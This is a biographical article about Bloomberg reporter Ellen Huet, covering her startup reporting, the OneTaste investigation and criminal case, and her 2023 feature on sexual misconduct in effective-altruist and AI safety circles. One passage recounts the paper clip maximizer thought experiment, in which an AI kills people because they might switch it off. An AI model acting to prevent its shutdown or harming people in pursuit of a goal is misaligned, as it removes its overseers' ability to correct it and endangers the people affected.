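# Ellen Huet: Bloomberg technology reporter and host of the podcast Foundering

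## Education, early newsroom posts and the Bloomberg beat

Ellen Huet is an American journalist who writes features about Silicon Valley for Bloomberg News and its magazine, Bloomberg Businessweek. She mostly covers young technology companies, their founders, and the people who work for them or believe in them. She is best known for three works. Her investigation of OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in what it called orgasmic meditation, began as a 2018 article and grew into a book. The second is a 2023 feature on the circles in Silicon Valley most worried about artificial intelligence, and the third is a 2024 season of the Bloomberg podcast Foundering about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

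Huet's own page for *Empire of Orgasm*, her book about OneTaste, lists her as a features writer at Bloomberg News. She still covered technology there in March 2026, when Reid (2026) interviewed her for a podcast about writers' working habits in *How Award-Winning Journo & Author Ellen Huet Writes*.

### From the campus paper to Forbes

Huet attended Stanford University, where she was a senior staff writer and managing news editor at the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily. Online summaries of her career also list a bachelor's degree in English and political science, but this is unconfirmed. The author biographies on Audible's *Ellen Huet* and at Otherppl with Brad Listi (2025), a podcast of interviews with writers, describe her jobs but not her education.

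Her first job was covering crime for the San Francisco Chronicle, which she joined straight out of college, according to Reid. Miami Book Fair's *Ellen Huet* lists breaking news as part of the job too. KCRW's *Ellen Huet*, a guest page at a Los Angeles radio station, lists two discussions that suggest how her work changed over the next few years. The first, from July 2013, is about the Asiana Airlines jet that hit a sea wall while landing in San Francisco. The second, from August 2017, is about the engineer Google fired over a memo attacking its diversity policies.

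Huet's list of selected work still includes one Chronicle story, an investigation of the backlog at the city's medical examiner. The office rules on the cause of sudden, violent or unexplained deaths, so a backlog can delay final death certificates for months and hold up insurance claims and criminal cases. The chief medical examiner resigned after the investigation, and Huet, in *Selected Writing*, credits the investigation with having led to the resignation. She may well be right, but this is her own account of her effect, and officials who leave under pressure often have more than one reason.

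From the Chronicle she moved to Forbes as a staff writer on technology and its effects on society, and in December 2015 to Bloomberg.

### Startups, and the people behind them

One of Huet's first notable stories at Bloomberg, in April 2016, was about chatbots. Several startups were then selling software assistants that booked meetings or ran errands by email and text message. A customer would copy the assistant into an email thread and get a reply proposing a time. Huet reported that people were doing a good part of this work. At companies such as x.ai and Clara Labs, workers read the incoming messages, checked or corrected the software's guess about what the customer wanted, and in some cases wrote the reply. The companies said the software learned from each correction and would need less human help over time. This was an accurate description of machine learning, but a weaker answer to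 customers who thought no stranger was reading their mail, or to workers who spent long shifts imitating a machine.

That September she shared a byline with Peter Waldman and Olivia Zaleski on a Businessweek feature about Hampton Creek, a maker of egg-free mayonnaise. Longform's *Ellen Huet*, a page on a site that recommended long magazine articles, lists the feature under both crime and food. The reporters found that Hampton Creek had paid contractors to buy its mayonnaise from shops, which could make demand look stronger than it was while the company was raising money. Hampton Creek said the purchases were mostly for quality control. Federal authorities opened inquiries but closed them in 2017 without bringing charges. The purchases are well established, but it remains unproven that the company meant to mislead investors.

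The Juicero story is probably the one most people have heard of. Juicero was a San Francisco startup that had raised about $120 million, some of it from Google's venture capital arm, to sell a $400 juice press. The press connected to the internet and squeezed packs of chopped fruit and vegetables that only Juicero sold. In April 2017 Huet and Zaleski reported that some of the company's investors had been surprised to discover that a person could squeeze the packs by hand. The reporters tried it themselves and got almost as much juice as the machine did, about as fast.

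Jeff Dunn, Juicero's chief executive, replied that the press also scanned each pack and refused any that had expired or been recalled. He also offered buyers their money back. Juicero stopped selling presses and packs that September. It is hard to tell how much the story contributed, since the company had already cut the price from $700 and the machine was expensive to build. The story's evidence is unusually solid because anyone with a pack could repeat the test by hand, whereas readers of most of Huet's later work have to trust what people told her.

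Her shorter news stories from these years are often about workers. *Ellen Huet*, Fortune's archive of her republished Bloomberg stories, includes one from February 2019 on Instacart, the grocery delivery company, which changed its pay policy after its shoppers protested that it was counting customers' tips towards their promised minimum pay. Later that year she and Mark Bergen wrote about the contract workers who worked alongside Google's employees. In the spring of 2021 she covered the many resignations at Basecamp, a software company that had banned political talk at work, and reported with Karen Toulon that technology companies with public pledges to Black communities had fewer Black employees. Many of these stories have two or three bylines, and readers can't tell who found what.

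Huet is sceptical of technology companies, but she also reports on technology that works. In February 2024 she and Ashlee Vance wrote about the use of AI to read scrolls from Herculaneum, a Roman town buried by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. The heat turned the scrolls to charcoal, and they crumble when anyone tries to unroll them, so researchers scan them with X-rays and use software to trace and flatten the layers on a screen. The ink and the charred papyrus are both carbon, so they look nearly the same in the scans. Contestants in a prize competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, trained a model on small patches where a faint cracked texture revealed the ink, then ran it on the rest. The three winners shared $700,000 for recovering passages from a lost work of Greek philosophy on pleasure, the first long text that anyone had read from an unopened scroll.

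Her list also includes stories about Zyn nicotine pouches and the influencers who promote them, a spying scandal between two startups that sell human resources software, and the Swiss inventors of a steel hand drum who have used copyright law against its imitators. Her biography at Otherppl with Brad Listi mentions an interest in "strange and complex subcultures". The drum story, OneTaste and the AI safety world all fit that interest better than they fit an ordinary technology beat.

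### WeWork and the first season of Foundering

Huet covered WeWork for longer than any other company, and it was the subject of her first podcast. WeWork took long leases on office buildings, fitted them out attractively, and rented desks and rooms to other businesses for short periods at a higher price. This works well when the desks are full, but in a downturn the tenants can leave within months and the company still owes rent for a decade or more. Investors nonetheless valued WeWork at $47 billion in early 2019, largely because its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, had persuaded them that it was a technology company rather than a landlord.

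In April 2019 Huet reported that WeWork had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. *WeWork Wants to Become Its Own Landlord With Latest Spending Spree*, also published before the collapse, described a $2.9 billion fund that would buy buildings and rent space in them to WeWork. Neumann already owned stakes in buildings that WeWork leased, a conflict of interest that the fund was partly meant to resolve.

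The public filing in August showed fast-growing revenue of $1.8 billion for 2018, a loss of about $1.9 billion, and the extent of Neumann's control. By 10 September WeWork's biggest investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, wanted to shelve the offering. Neumann stepped down as chief executive later that month. On 3 October Huet and Gillian Tan reported that executives had told staff to expect about 2,000 layoffs. On 23 October they reported that employees were furious about the payout of more than $1 billion that Neumann stood to receive in SoftBank's rescue. Huet was still covering WeWork in October 2023, when it was preparing to file for bankruptcy.

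Foundering grew out of this coverage. In November 2019, Bloomberg released a mini-documentary in which Huet explains WeWork's rise and fall. In *Selected Talks & Media*, she describes WeWork as a story she covered closely and then turned into a podcast. The seven-part season came out in 2020. Its first episode, "Capitalist Kibbutz", is named after Neumann's phrase for WeWork; he had lived on a kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement, as a boy. Huet reported and hosted the season and co-wrote the scripts with Shawn Wen, Foundering's executive producer.

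The podcast's makers knew in 2020 how WeWork had ended, which made it easy to present every early scene as a warning. Huet's news stories from the spring of 2019 are a useful check because she wrote them while WeWork was still valued at $47 billion.

The seven episodes became the first season of a series in which each season tells the story of one technology company or figure. Huet credits the journalists at Bloomberg Technology with creating Foundering, and Wen, who has been executive producer of every season, with how good it sounds. Other hosts presented the second, third and fourth seasons, on TikTok, Amazon and the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee. Huet returned to host the fifth, on OpenAI.

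### Awards

Huet's first prizes date from 2020, at least two for work on WeWork. SABEW in the table is the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, an association of business journalists. Huet and Wen were finalists with the WeWork season for the Livingston Awards, which are for journalists under 35.

| Result | Award | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | SABEW Best in Business, audio (WeWork season, with Wen) | 2020 |
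| Winner | San Francisco Press Club, podcast | 2020 |
| Winner | Bay Area Journalism Awards, digital breaking news (WeWork's IPO filing) | 2020 |
| Second place | National Headliner Awards | 2021 |
| Silver | New York Festivals Radio Awards | 2024 |
| Bronze | Signal Awards, best writing | 2024 |
| Finalist | Livingston Award (WeWork season, with Wen) | 2021 |
| Finalist | Online Journalism Awards, audio series | 2021 |
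| Honorable mention | SABEW Larry Birger Young Business Journalist Award | 2019 |
| Honorable mention | SABEW Best in Business, audio | 2024 |

### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

Readers of two of Huet's best-known works, the 2023 feature and the OpenAI season, need to know three terms. Rationalists are a community that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong; they try to reason without bias, and many fear that AI will become dangerous. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which for many in the field includes human extinction. The three share people, money and ideas. Yudkowsky founded one of the earliest AI safety organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute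 in Berkeley, and many effective altruists give their donations or careers to AI safety because they think so much is at stake. But an effective altruist may care only about another cause, such as malaria, and some AI safety researchers have never read LessWrong.

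## The OneTaste investigation and the book that followed

OneTaste, which Nicole Daedone co-founded in 2004, taught orgasmic meditation, or OM. One partner, usually a man, stroked a woman's clitoris with a gloved fingertip for exactly 15 minutes. He stayed clothed, she undressed from the waist down, and she owed him nothing in return. The company said OM was separate from sex and would make women more confident and men more sensitive to what women want. Few people had heard of OneTaste until 2009, when the New York Times put it on the front page of its style section. A 2011 TEDx talk by Daedone drew almost 1.5 million views.

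A person could learn OM in a day, so OneTaste's income depended largely on selling further courses. Huet's investigation, *The Dark Side of the Orgasmic Meditation Company*, appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek in June 2018. By then, a newcomer typically started at a free or nearly free event, where staff sold a $199 introductory class. At that class, students heard about a $499 weekend, a $4,000 retreat, a $12,000 coaching programme and a $16,000 "intensive". For $60,000, they could take as many courses as they liked for a year and sit in the front row. OneTaste said that 6,500 people had taken the introductory class and about 1,400 had taken the coaching programme, roughly one for every five introductory students.

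### The 2018 article

Huet wrote mainly about people who had stayed and gone to work for the company. She interviewed 16 former staff and members, some of whom had been involved as recently as 2017. Most spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retribution.

They described heavy pressure to spend. Former staff said OneTaste taught that money was only an emotional obstacle and encouraged students to take out several credit cards. Michal, a teacher's assistant who came to her first event in late 2014, said that Rachel Cherwitz, the head of sales, opened a laptop and helped her apply for a credit card. Michal married a fellow member, and by the time they left in September 2015 the couple had spent more than $150,000. Ruwan Meepagala worked for OneTaste for about two years and left owing $30,000. The company denied manipulating anyone into buying courses.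 But its chief executive, Joanna Van Vleck, conceded that "we took money from people that we shouldn't have", and said the company had since changed its policies.

The labour allegations are harder to judge because work and private life were so mixed. Sales staff shared houses, often slept two to a bed, began OM at about seven in the morning and finished the day by running the evening's public event. Michal said she spent more than 80 hours most weeks on the group's activities, for a $900 monthly stipend and $200 or $300 in commission. If all of that counts as work, she earned a little over $3 an hour. OneTaste answered that staff chose their lifestyle freely, that startups often have long hours, and that it had used timesheets and paid overtime since 2016. Meepagala made a more straightforward complaint, saying he worked around 100 hours a week and was told to record 30.

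The most serious allegations were about sex. Former staff said managers often told them to have sex or OM with colleagues and customers, sometimes just before a sales call. They also described "aversion practice", a teaching that people gain power by performing sexual acts they do not want. Few said that anyone had forced them to do something they had explicitly refused, though one former employee spoke of being pushed and cornered. OneTaste said it had never required any employee to perform a sexual act, but Van Vleck acknowledged that supervisors might have suggested such things as friends. Huet also revealed that the company paid $325,000 in 2015 to settle a dispute with a former sales representative, who had said that Cherwitz and others ordered her to sleep with customers and managers. The settlement shows that someone had made this complaint three years before Huet published anything,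 though a settlement isn't an admission.

When many people describe the same sales methods and teachings, their accounts are good evidence that these existed but much weaker evidence of how often they did harm, since people who left unhappy are more likely to talk to a reporter. Nine former staff and customers said OneTaste's courses had brought them close relationships and new comfort with their sexuality, but the company had picked them to speak. Some of Huet's critical sources had mixed feelings. Hamza Tayeb, who spent about a decade in OneTaste and was married to Cherwitz for part of that time, said it had taught him leadership skills and useful spiritual ideas but also had an "undue influence" over the people inside.

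### What the article caused and what merely followed

Cherwitz resigned in May 2018, around the time Businessweek began asking about OneTaste's sales practices. In July one of the owners, Anjuli Ayer, replaced Van Vleck as chief executive. In October the company shut its centres in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London and moved its teaching online, as Huet reported in Bloomberg's *OneTaste stops orgasmic meditation classes, all locations set to close*. OneTaste said the decision had nothing to do with the allegations.

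In November, Bloomberg's *FBI Is Probing OneTaste, a Sexuality Wellness Company* reported that agents from the FBI's New York office had interviewed several people connected with OneTaste. The agents asked, among other things, whether the company pressured workers into sex to close a sale. Evans (2025), in *Ellen Huet on OneTaste, WeWork and why AI is the future*, wrote that Huet's article inspired the investigation. This is likely, given the timing and the questions, but nobody has shown it. The FBI would not confirm that an investigation existed, and the prosecutors who later brought charges did not mention the article in their announcement. Former members could also have gone to the FBI on their own.

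The article's more certain effects are modest. It made the allegations and the settlement public, and OneTaste denied the allegations in a long series of blog posts, according to Tonight's *They ran sexual-wellness communes promising orgasmic utopia*. Netflix later released a documentary about the company, and Netflix Tudum's *Real Story of ‘Orgasm Inc’* credits Huet with first reporting what the former members said.

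### The criminal case

Almost five years after the article, on 6 June 2023, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment charging Daedone and Cherwitz with one count of forced labour conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Under US law, forced labour includes getting people to work by making them believe they will suffer serious harm if they stop. Since 2008, the legal definition of serious harm has included psychological, financial and reputational harm as well as physical harm. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit the crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone carried it out.

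In *OneTaste Founder and Former Head of Sales Indicted for Forced Labor Conspiracy*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged that the two women sought out people with past trauma and led them into debt. The office alleged that the women then watched members constantly in communal homes, withheld their wages, and groomed them for sex with investors and clients.

The trial began in May 2025 and lasted five weeks. Nine former members and employees testified for the prosecution, and on 9 June the jury convicted both defendants. *Founder of Sexual Wellness Company "OneTaste" and Former Head of Sales Convicted*, the prosecutors' summary of the evidence, closely matches Huet's article on debt, unpaid hours and sex with customers. Some of the evidence was new, including testimony from three witnesses that they had become "handlers" for OneTaste's first investor, who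 was also Daedone's boyfriend, and had lived with him, cooked for him and performed sexual acts at his direction. The match strongly supports the article because the witnesses spoke under oath and faced cross-examination. The two accounts may not be fully independent, since most of Huet's sources were anonymous and some of them could be the same women.

On 30 March 2026 Judge Diane Gujarati sentenced Daedone to nine years and Cherwitz to 78 months. Daedone must also forfeit $12 million, the price she sold the company for in 2017, and the court awarded seven victims $887,877.64 in restitution, according to prosecutors in *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*. The judge called the harm to victims "long-lasting, if not irreparable", according to Courthouse News' *Judge blasts lack of remorse from ‘sex cult’ founder*.

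Huet reported on the case throughout. She co-wrote Bloomberg's report of the charges, which Fortune (2023) republished, and wrote *OneTaste Founder Sentenced to 9 Years in Prison* (2026) with Patricia Hurtado. By then she had also published a book about Daedone's downfall, so she had a stake in the story she was reporting.

### The objections

The defence argued that the witnesses had been free to leave and did so when they wanted to, as Marcelo (2025) reported in *Leaders of ‘orgasmic meditation’ women’s wellness company OneTaste convicted*. Prosecutors replied that if educated, thoughtful women had stayed, the coercion must have been powerful. An opinion piece hostile to the prosecution, National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), objects that no evidence could count against this theory. When asked how she could have been both happy and brainwashed, one witness said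 the happiness was part of the brainwashing.

This is a good objection to the talk of brainwashing, but much of the case does not depend on that claim. A worker with large debts, unpaid wages and a boss who threatens to fire her can be under real pressure while thinking clearly. The piece also argues that prosecutors turned persuasive speech into a crime, and it treats Daedone's teachings as the only means of coercion alleged, although the indictment lists several others.

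Frank Parlato, who has written repeatedly in the two women's defence, makes a different complaint in *OneTaste Case Raises Questions Over Forced-Labor Conspiracy Charge* (September 2026), which is that they are in prison for an agreement. A prosecutor did tell the jury that whether the victims had "actually suffered serious harm" was not the question. Conspiracy law normally works this way, and people who plan a bank robbery can be guilty even if they never reach the bank. But Parlato is right that the charge was unusual. In every earlier federal forced labour conspiracy case the defence could find, prosecutors had also charged a completed crime. The jury found that Daedone and Cherwitz agreed to obtain labour by illegal means. Because the charge was conspiracy, it did not have to decide whether each woman's account was true, let alone each allegation in Huet's article.

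Parlato also contrasts the nine unhappy women with the roughly 35,000 people who took OneTaste's courses. Prosecutors called nine former members, but Huet had found 16 former insiders willing to talk by 2018. Few of the 35,000 can have worked for OneTaste or lived in its communal houses, where most of the alleged abuse took place. Still, Parlato has a point about the people nobody hears from, since neither a trial nor an investigation based on former members can show what share of the staff felt exploited, or how many customers took a course or two and were glad of it. The defence wanted to call satisfied participants, but according to the National Law Review piece, the judge would admit only those who had been with the government's witnesses "24/7", which in practice excluded them all.

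Other objections concern the people who complained and how investigators treated them. Libertarian Guide's *The Weak, Weird Case Against a Supposed ‘Orgasm Cult’* attributes the complaints in the 2018 article to disgruntled former employees. OneTaste had said at the time that Meepagala now taught something like pickup artistry and was no moral authority. Neither point shows that a particular statement was false, and the chief executive had partly agreed with the complaints about debt. Huet and Bloomberg do not appear to have answered these criticisms in public. Law360's *FBI Told OneTaste Witness To Delete Evidence, Ex-Execs Say* reports the defence's claim that an FBI agent told a key witness to delete evidence. If true, this would be serious for the prosecution but would have little bearing on interviews that Huet did before the FBI's inquiry became public.

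The defence has filed a notice of appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Both women were in prison in September 2026, and no outlet seems to have reported a ruling.

### Empire of Orgasm

MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published *Empire of Orgasm* on 18 November 2025, five months after the verdict. Huet drew on more than 125 interviews, thousands of documents and hundreds of hours of footage, according to Briefly's *SF's 'orgasmic meditation' startup had sordid underbelly, new book shows*. That is a far broader base than the article had. The footage is especially useful because former members' later anger can't have affected it. The book's three parts cover the company's origins and Daedone's motives, its chaotic years of growth, and its collapse.

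Much of the book is about how OneTaste built loyalty and then used it. New members found friends, lovers, a home and a job in the same small group, so a member who fell out with a manager could lose them all at once. (Huet's 2023 feature describes a similar overlap of work, housing and friendship among Bay Area AI researchers.) The teachings also made it harder to refuse. Under "aversion practice", a member's reluctance to do something became a reason to do it. On a podcast about the book, Huet described this phrase and others, such as "getting off on any stroke", as tools for overriding people's boundaries. Some members also came to believe that leaving would ruin them spiritually. Laurie, a nurse who spoke to Huet for the 2018 article, had feared losing her soul.

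Explicit orders were often unnecessary at OneTaste. In Armchair Expert's *Ellen Huet (on wellness cults)* (2026), Huet discussed how status and the wish for approval can control people just as well. Her argument is persuasive, but it makes it harder to say exactly where OneTaste crossed a line, since plenty of lawful churches and startups also rely on status and approval.

Huet seems aware of the difficulty. *Sexual healing*, a post on the book blog That Shakespearean Rag, describes her as hesitant to reduce OneTaste to the category of a cult. But the word is in her subtitle, *Sex, Power, and the Downfall of a Wellness Cult*, which many people will see without reading the book.

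Reviews were mostly good. Helena Aeberli, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, praised Huet for giving the facts in context and without gawking, and noted that she barely appears in her own book. *Dark secrets of a wellness business* (Klein, 2025), in the Los Angeles Times, was also favourable. A more critical reviewer, quoted on the review site Book Marks, admired the research but thought Huet could have done more to explore how greed, self-interest and sexism make sexual exploitation worse in countercultural groups. The same reviewer described her as having a "clinical objectivity" that accepts what her former OneTaste sources told her. The reviewer seems to have meant this as praise, but OneTaste's defenders would say it is what is wrong with the book.

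## The 2023 feature on effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety

Huet's feature "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession" ran in Businessweek on 7 March 2023. Like her earlier article on OneTaste, it relies heavily on people who had left a close community or fallen out with it, in this case the overlapping Bay Area circles of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers. Many members of that community responded to her publicly.

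### A small world with a large mission

Huet begins her argument with how close these people were. They worked together, shared group houses, went to the same parties and dated one another, often in polyamorous relationships. Their circle included founders, investors and senior researchers who could help or end a young person's career. A woman who made a complaint might be accusing someone who was both her friend's housemate and her own next employer.

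These people also believed the world was at stake. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist who is also interviewed in the OpenAI podcast, told Huet that members had an unspoken sense of being "cosmically significant". He began spending time with rationalists in 2013, while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who weren't working on the problem.

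Huet concluded from this that people will excuse a great deal in a man whose work might help save everyone, because accusing him seems to do the world some harm. She also concluded that people with frightening jobs get no relief after work, because their housemates and friends share the same fear.

As funding grew, anyone starting a career had more to gain or lose. Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $2 million in 2015 and more than $100 million in 2021 to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the distant future. These causes include pandemic prevention as well as AI safety, so AI researchers received only part of the money. Huet also reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Sam Bankman-Fried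 had set up a $100-million-a-year fund for longtermist causes before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

Huet conceded that the alleged abuse does not make AI safety any less important. She closed with the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but it kills them because they might switch it off and their atoms could become paper clips. AI researchers use the story to explain how a machine with a single goal could destroy everything the goal leaves out. Huet argued that the researchers had the same fault, since they were so fixed on saving the world that they did not consider the people hurt along the way.

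The ending is clever but fits only some of the people in the article. Huet calls the abusive men opportunists who used the prospect of doom as an excuse, so they are not maximizers. Tunnel vision better describes the friends and mediators who protected them. Huet also wrote that few AI safety researchers seem to grasp the resemblance, which is a broad claim to base on interviews with some of the field's critics.

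### Who told her, and what they could know

Huet interviewed eight women from different levels of the community. Five said that men in it had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Sonia Joseph, who had moved to the Bay Area to work in AI, said that when she was 22, a startup founder of about 40 argued over dinner that sexual relationships between 12-year-old girls and adult men were normal. She said he then followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on her living room floor. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and filed a police report. She said people questioned her mental health afterward. Another woman said that a prominent AI researcher had abused her, and that she lost job offers and speaking invitations after confronting the researcher. She said people told her such allegations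 set back AI safety. Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house, recalled a mediator telling her to think about a man's career and "the consequences for the community".

The allegations of assault rest mainly on the women's word, as such allegations often do, and outsiders cannot check a story about an unnamed man. Huet's account of the aftermath has more support, because several women reported hearing much the same excuse. But the community is small, and some of them may have discussed their experiences with each other.

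In one case with written records, two people said in 2018 that Brent Dill had used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochistic scenarios. Both had been 19 when they were in relationships with him, and he was about twice their age. Dill volunteered and worked for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that ran rationality workshops. A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its inquiry into earlier claims against him, which largely cleared him. The committee called him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and praised his "sense of heroic responsibility". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events. He did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

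Her best evidence is that the committee wrote, as a point in Dill's favour, that he was useful to the mission, though this was only one committee.

Huet's main source for her claim about distress was Jessica Taylor, a MIRI employee who had published her own account on LessWrong. Taylor's work sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering that an AI could inflict. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She wrote that she had taken psychedelics, but also blamed a workplace where people routinely discussed such catastrophes. Huet reported similar episodes among several people Taylor knew, and two suicides. Taylor is a good witness to what she believed and what people around her talked about, but no one can say whether she would have fallen ill in another job.

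Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), said it was never clear to her how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer, and that people deferred to high-status members who called it vital. Her account supports the part of the argument about status, but it is not evidence of abuse.

### The overlap with TIME

A month before Huet's feature, TIME published a similar report on effective altruism. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment to assault, and the magazine interviewed more than 30 people in and around the movement. Its reporters checked the women's accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and spoke to others involved and to people the women had told soon afterwards.

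Joseph, Shen and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google, appear in both articles, and some of the anonymous women may too, so adding these seven women to Huet's eight would count some of them twice. TIME also dated what appears to be the same dinner to 2018, and Joseph's roommate confirmed hearing about it from her.

TIME also obtained a document that fits Huet's argument well. It is a shared file in which residents of a San Francisco group house, about a third of them effective altruists, discussed what to do after two women complained in late 2021 about a man who helped run the house. One resident estimated that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated that anyone in the house had a 27% to 96% chance of living with such a person.

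The arithmetic works for a house of about 31 people. At the lower rate, the chance that all 31 are innocent is 0.99 to the 31st power, or 73%, so the chance that at least one is guilty is 27%. But the residents had two women's accounts of one particular man and needed to know how likely it was that he had done what the women described, which this calculation doesn't estimate. He denied it and eventually gave up his role.

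### What forum readers objected to

Some readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum accused Huet of making old events look current. One wrote that she had left most of the incidents undated, although many were years old. Huet dated the Dill and Taylor cases, but not most of the others. The same reader wrote that no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's three weeks in hospital six years earlier. Exact dates can identify a woman who wants to stay anonymous, but approximate dates would have been safer and would still have told readers whether an incident happened in 2012 or 2022.

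Readers also complained that the article didn't mention bans. Several thought they recognised one of the unnamed men and pointed out that organisers had barred him from some rationalist gatherings. Even people who defended the article agreed that Huet should have mentioned this, but they added that the exclusion was inconsistent. In 2020 the man spoke at an unofficial online meetup, which the organisers advertised on LessWrong without objection, and a senior figure at CFAR later apologised for her part in excluding him.

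People also disagreed about the Dill case. One commenter thought it reflected well on the community, since almost everyone outside CFAR had demanded that he go. Others replied that CFAR had investigated him and stood by him until the outcry. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more to a woman deciding whether to report someone, because a private complaint doesn't produce an outcry.

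A commenter on the EA Forum argued that readers can't judge the anonymous cases by the ones they recognise, because women whose communities had backed them could safely let Bloomberg print identifying details, while women who had faced retaliation could not. The recognisable cases would therefore tend to be the ones that ended well. Another commenter answered that a woman might also stay anonymous because she had never reported the incident, or because someone had already dealt with it. The first explanation seems more likely for the women who told Huet they had lost work, but outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to the others.

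It is also unclear how Huet found the eight women, and, as with OneTaste, unhappy people may have been more willing to talk. A female AI safety researcher wrote on LessWrong that she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community. Someone replied that abusers choose their victims and can be charming to everyone else. Another woman in the field wrote that she had experienced abuse in the community, and that the dismissive comments made her want to leave the forum.

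### The missing comparison

Many critics pointed out that Huet's article gave no rate of harassment for any other group. Her defenders answered that victims under-report sexual assault and that women who leave a community drop out of its figures. The critics replied that both happen everywhere, so they should cancel out in a comparison unless they are worse among rationalists. That logic is correct, but the two sides disagree about whether people in the rationalist community discourage complaints more than people elsewhere.

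One commenter's example assumes that 1% of men harass women and that a group of 1,000 people is 10% women. The group has 900 men, so it has 9 harassers and 100 women. An evenly split group of the same size has 5 harassers and 500 women. The table adds a group that is 70% male because a 2020 survey cited by TIME put the share of men in effective altruism slightly above that.

| Women in a group of 1,000 | Men | Harassers (1% of men) | Harassers per 100 women |
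|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 700 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1 |

If each harasser targets the same number of women in any group, a woman in the first group faces nine times the risk of a woman in the last. In a group with 30% women, the risk is a little over twice that in the last group. If each harasser instead targets a fixed share of the women he meets, the risk depends only on the number of harassers, and is less than twice as high in the first group as in the last (9 to 5).

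So women in a mostly male community could suffer more harassment even if its men are no worse than other men and AI has nothing to do with it. This weakens Huet's explanation, but the women's risk is higher whatever the cause. The 1% figure is invented, and the commenter thought of reasons the true share might be higher among effective altruists (a readiness to break social norms) or lower (shyness, high moral standards). The example also leaves out what happens after a woman complains.

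There was a little data on sexual harassment. A 2018 survey of readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, included 99 women who identified as effective altruists and 270 who did not. At work, 18% of the effective altruists and 20% of the other women reported ever having been sexually harassed. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and most of the harassment probably had nothing to do with effective altruism, since the questions covered a whole lifetime. Among women in California, the effective altruists reported higher rates than the others, but that sample was even smaller, and the effective altruists in it were younger.

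Some of Huet's defenders thought the comparison was irrelevant because any abuse is worth reporting. Another reader replied that Huet had also attributed the abuse to the community's obsession with AI, and that it needs no special explanation if members behave no worse than other people. This is a fair criticism of her statement that harassment and abuse are "distressingly common", which eight interviews can't establish. It is a weaker criticism of her account of how abuse was excused, because a community with an ordinary amount of abuse can still have its own way of excusing it, as CFAR's committee did.

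### What the organisations did, and what they measured

No organisation seems to have credited Huet's feature with prompting a change. Most of what followed came from TIME's report, which had described, without naming him, an influential man who housed a job candidate in his home and made a sexual remark to her. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had known about the incident since 2021. After the report, she told the board of Effective Ventures in Britain, the charity that CEA was part of, that the man was a board member. He resigned on 11 February 2023. The remaining board members, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that a law firm would investigate his conduct and CEA's handling of it.

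In 2024 the British and American boards of EV reported that the man had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, in some cases after Wise had told him this was inappropriate. The boards banned him from their activities for two years, and he called the overall impression the findings gave broadly accurate. They also found that Wise was his friend, that few people checked her decisions and that CEA had no clear policy on when to alert the board. They judged the mistakes unintentional and disciplined nobody at CEA. CEA's complaints team now assigns more than one person to most cases and passes a case on when a caseworker knows the people involved.

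The inquiry supports Huet's view that a close community protects its influential members. But the boards identified friendship and weak procedures as the causes, and both exist in many places where people aren't worried about AI.

A later case raised doubts about how much had changed. Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, wrote that a colleague at CEA had circulated a document that described her rape, which had happened outside work, and speculated about her mental health. At least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. The chief executive was among the first to receive it, in November 2024, and nobody investigated until she complained nine months later. An outside lawyer found that this was harassment. CEA kept the colleague on, and Fran resigned.

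She appealed, and a second investigator found sexual harassment under British law and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent it, according to *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. The colleague then left, and CEA reached a settlement with her that allowed her to write about it. The findings are public only through her account, but the chief executive apologised under her post and accepted that CEA had made substantial mistakes. He said staff had focused on treating the document as a confidential complaint about a colleague. The earlier reforms concerned the team that takes complaints from the wider movement, but in this case managers and human resources were at fault. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone excused it because of AI.

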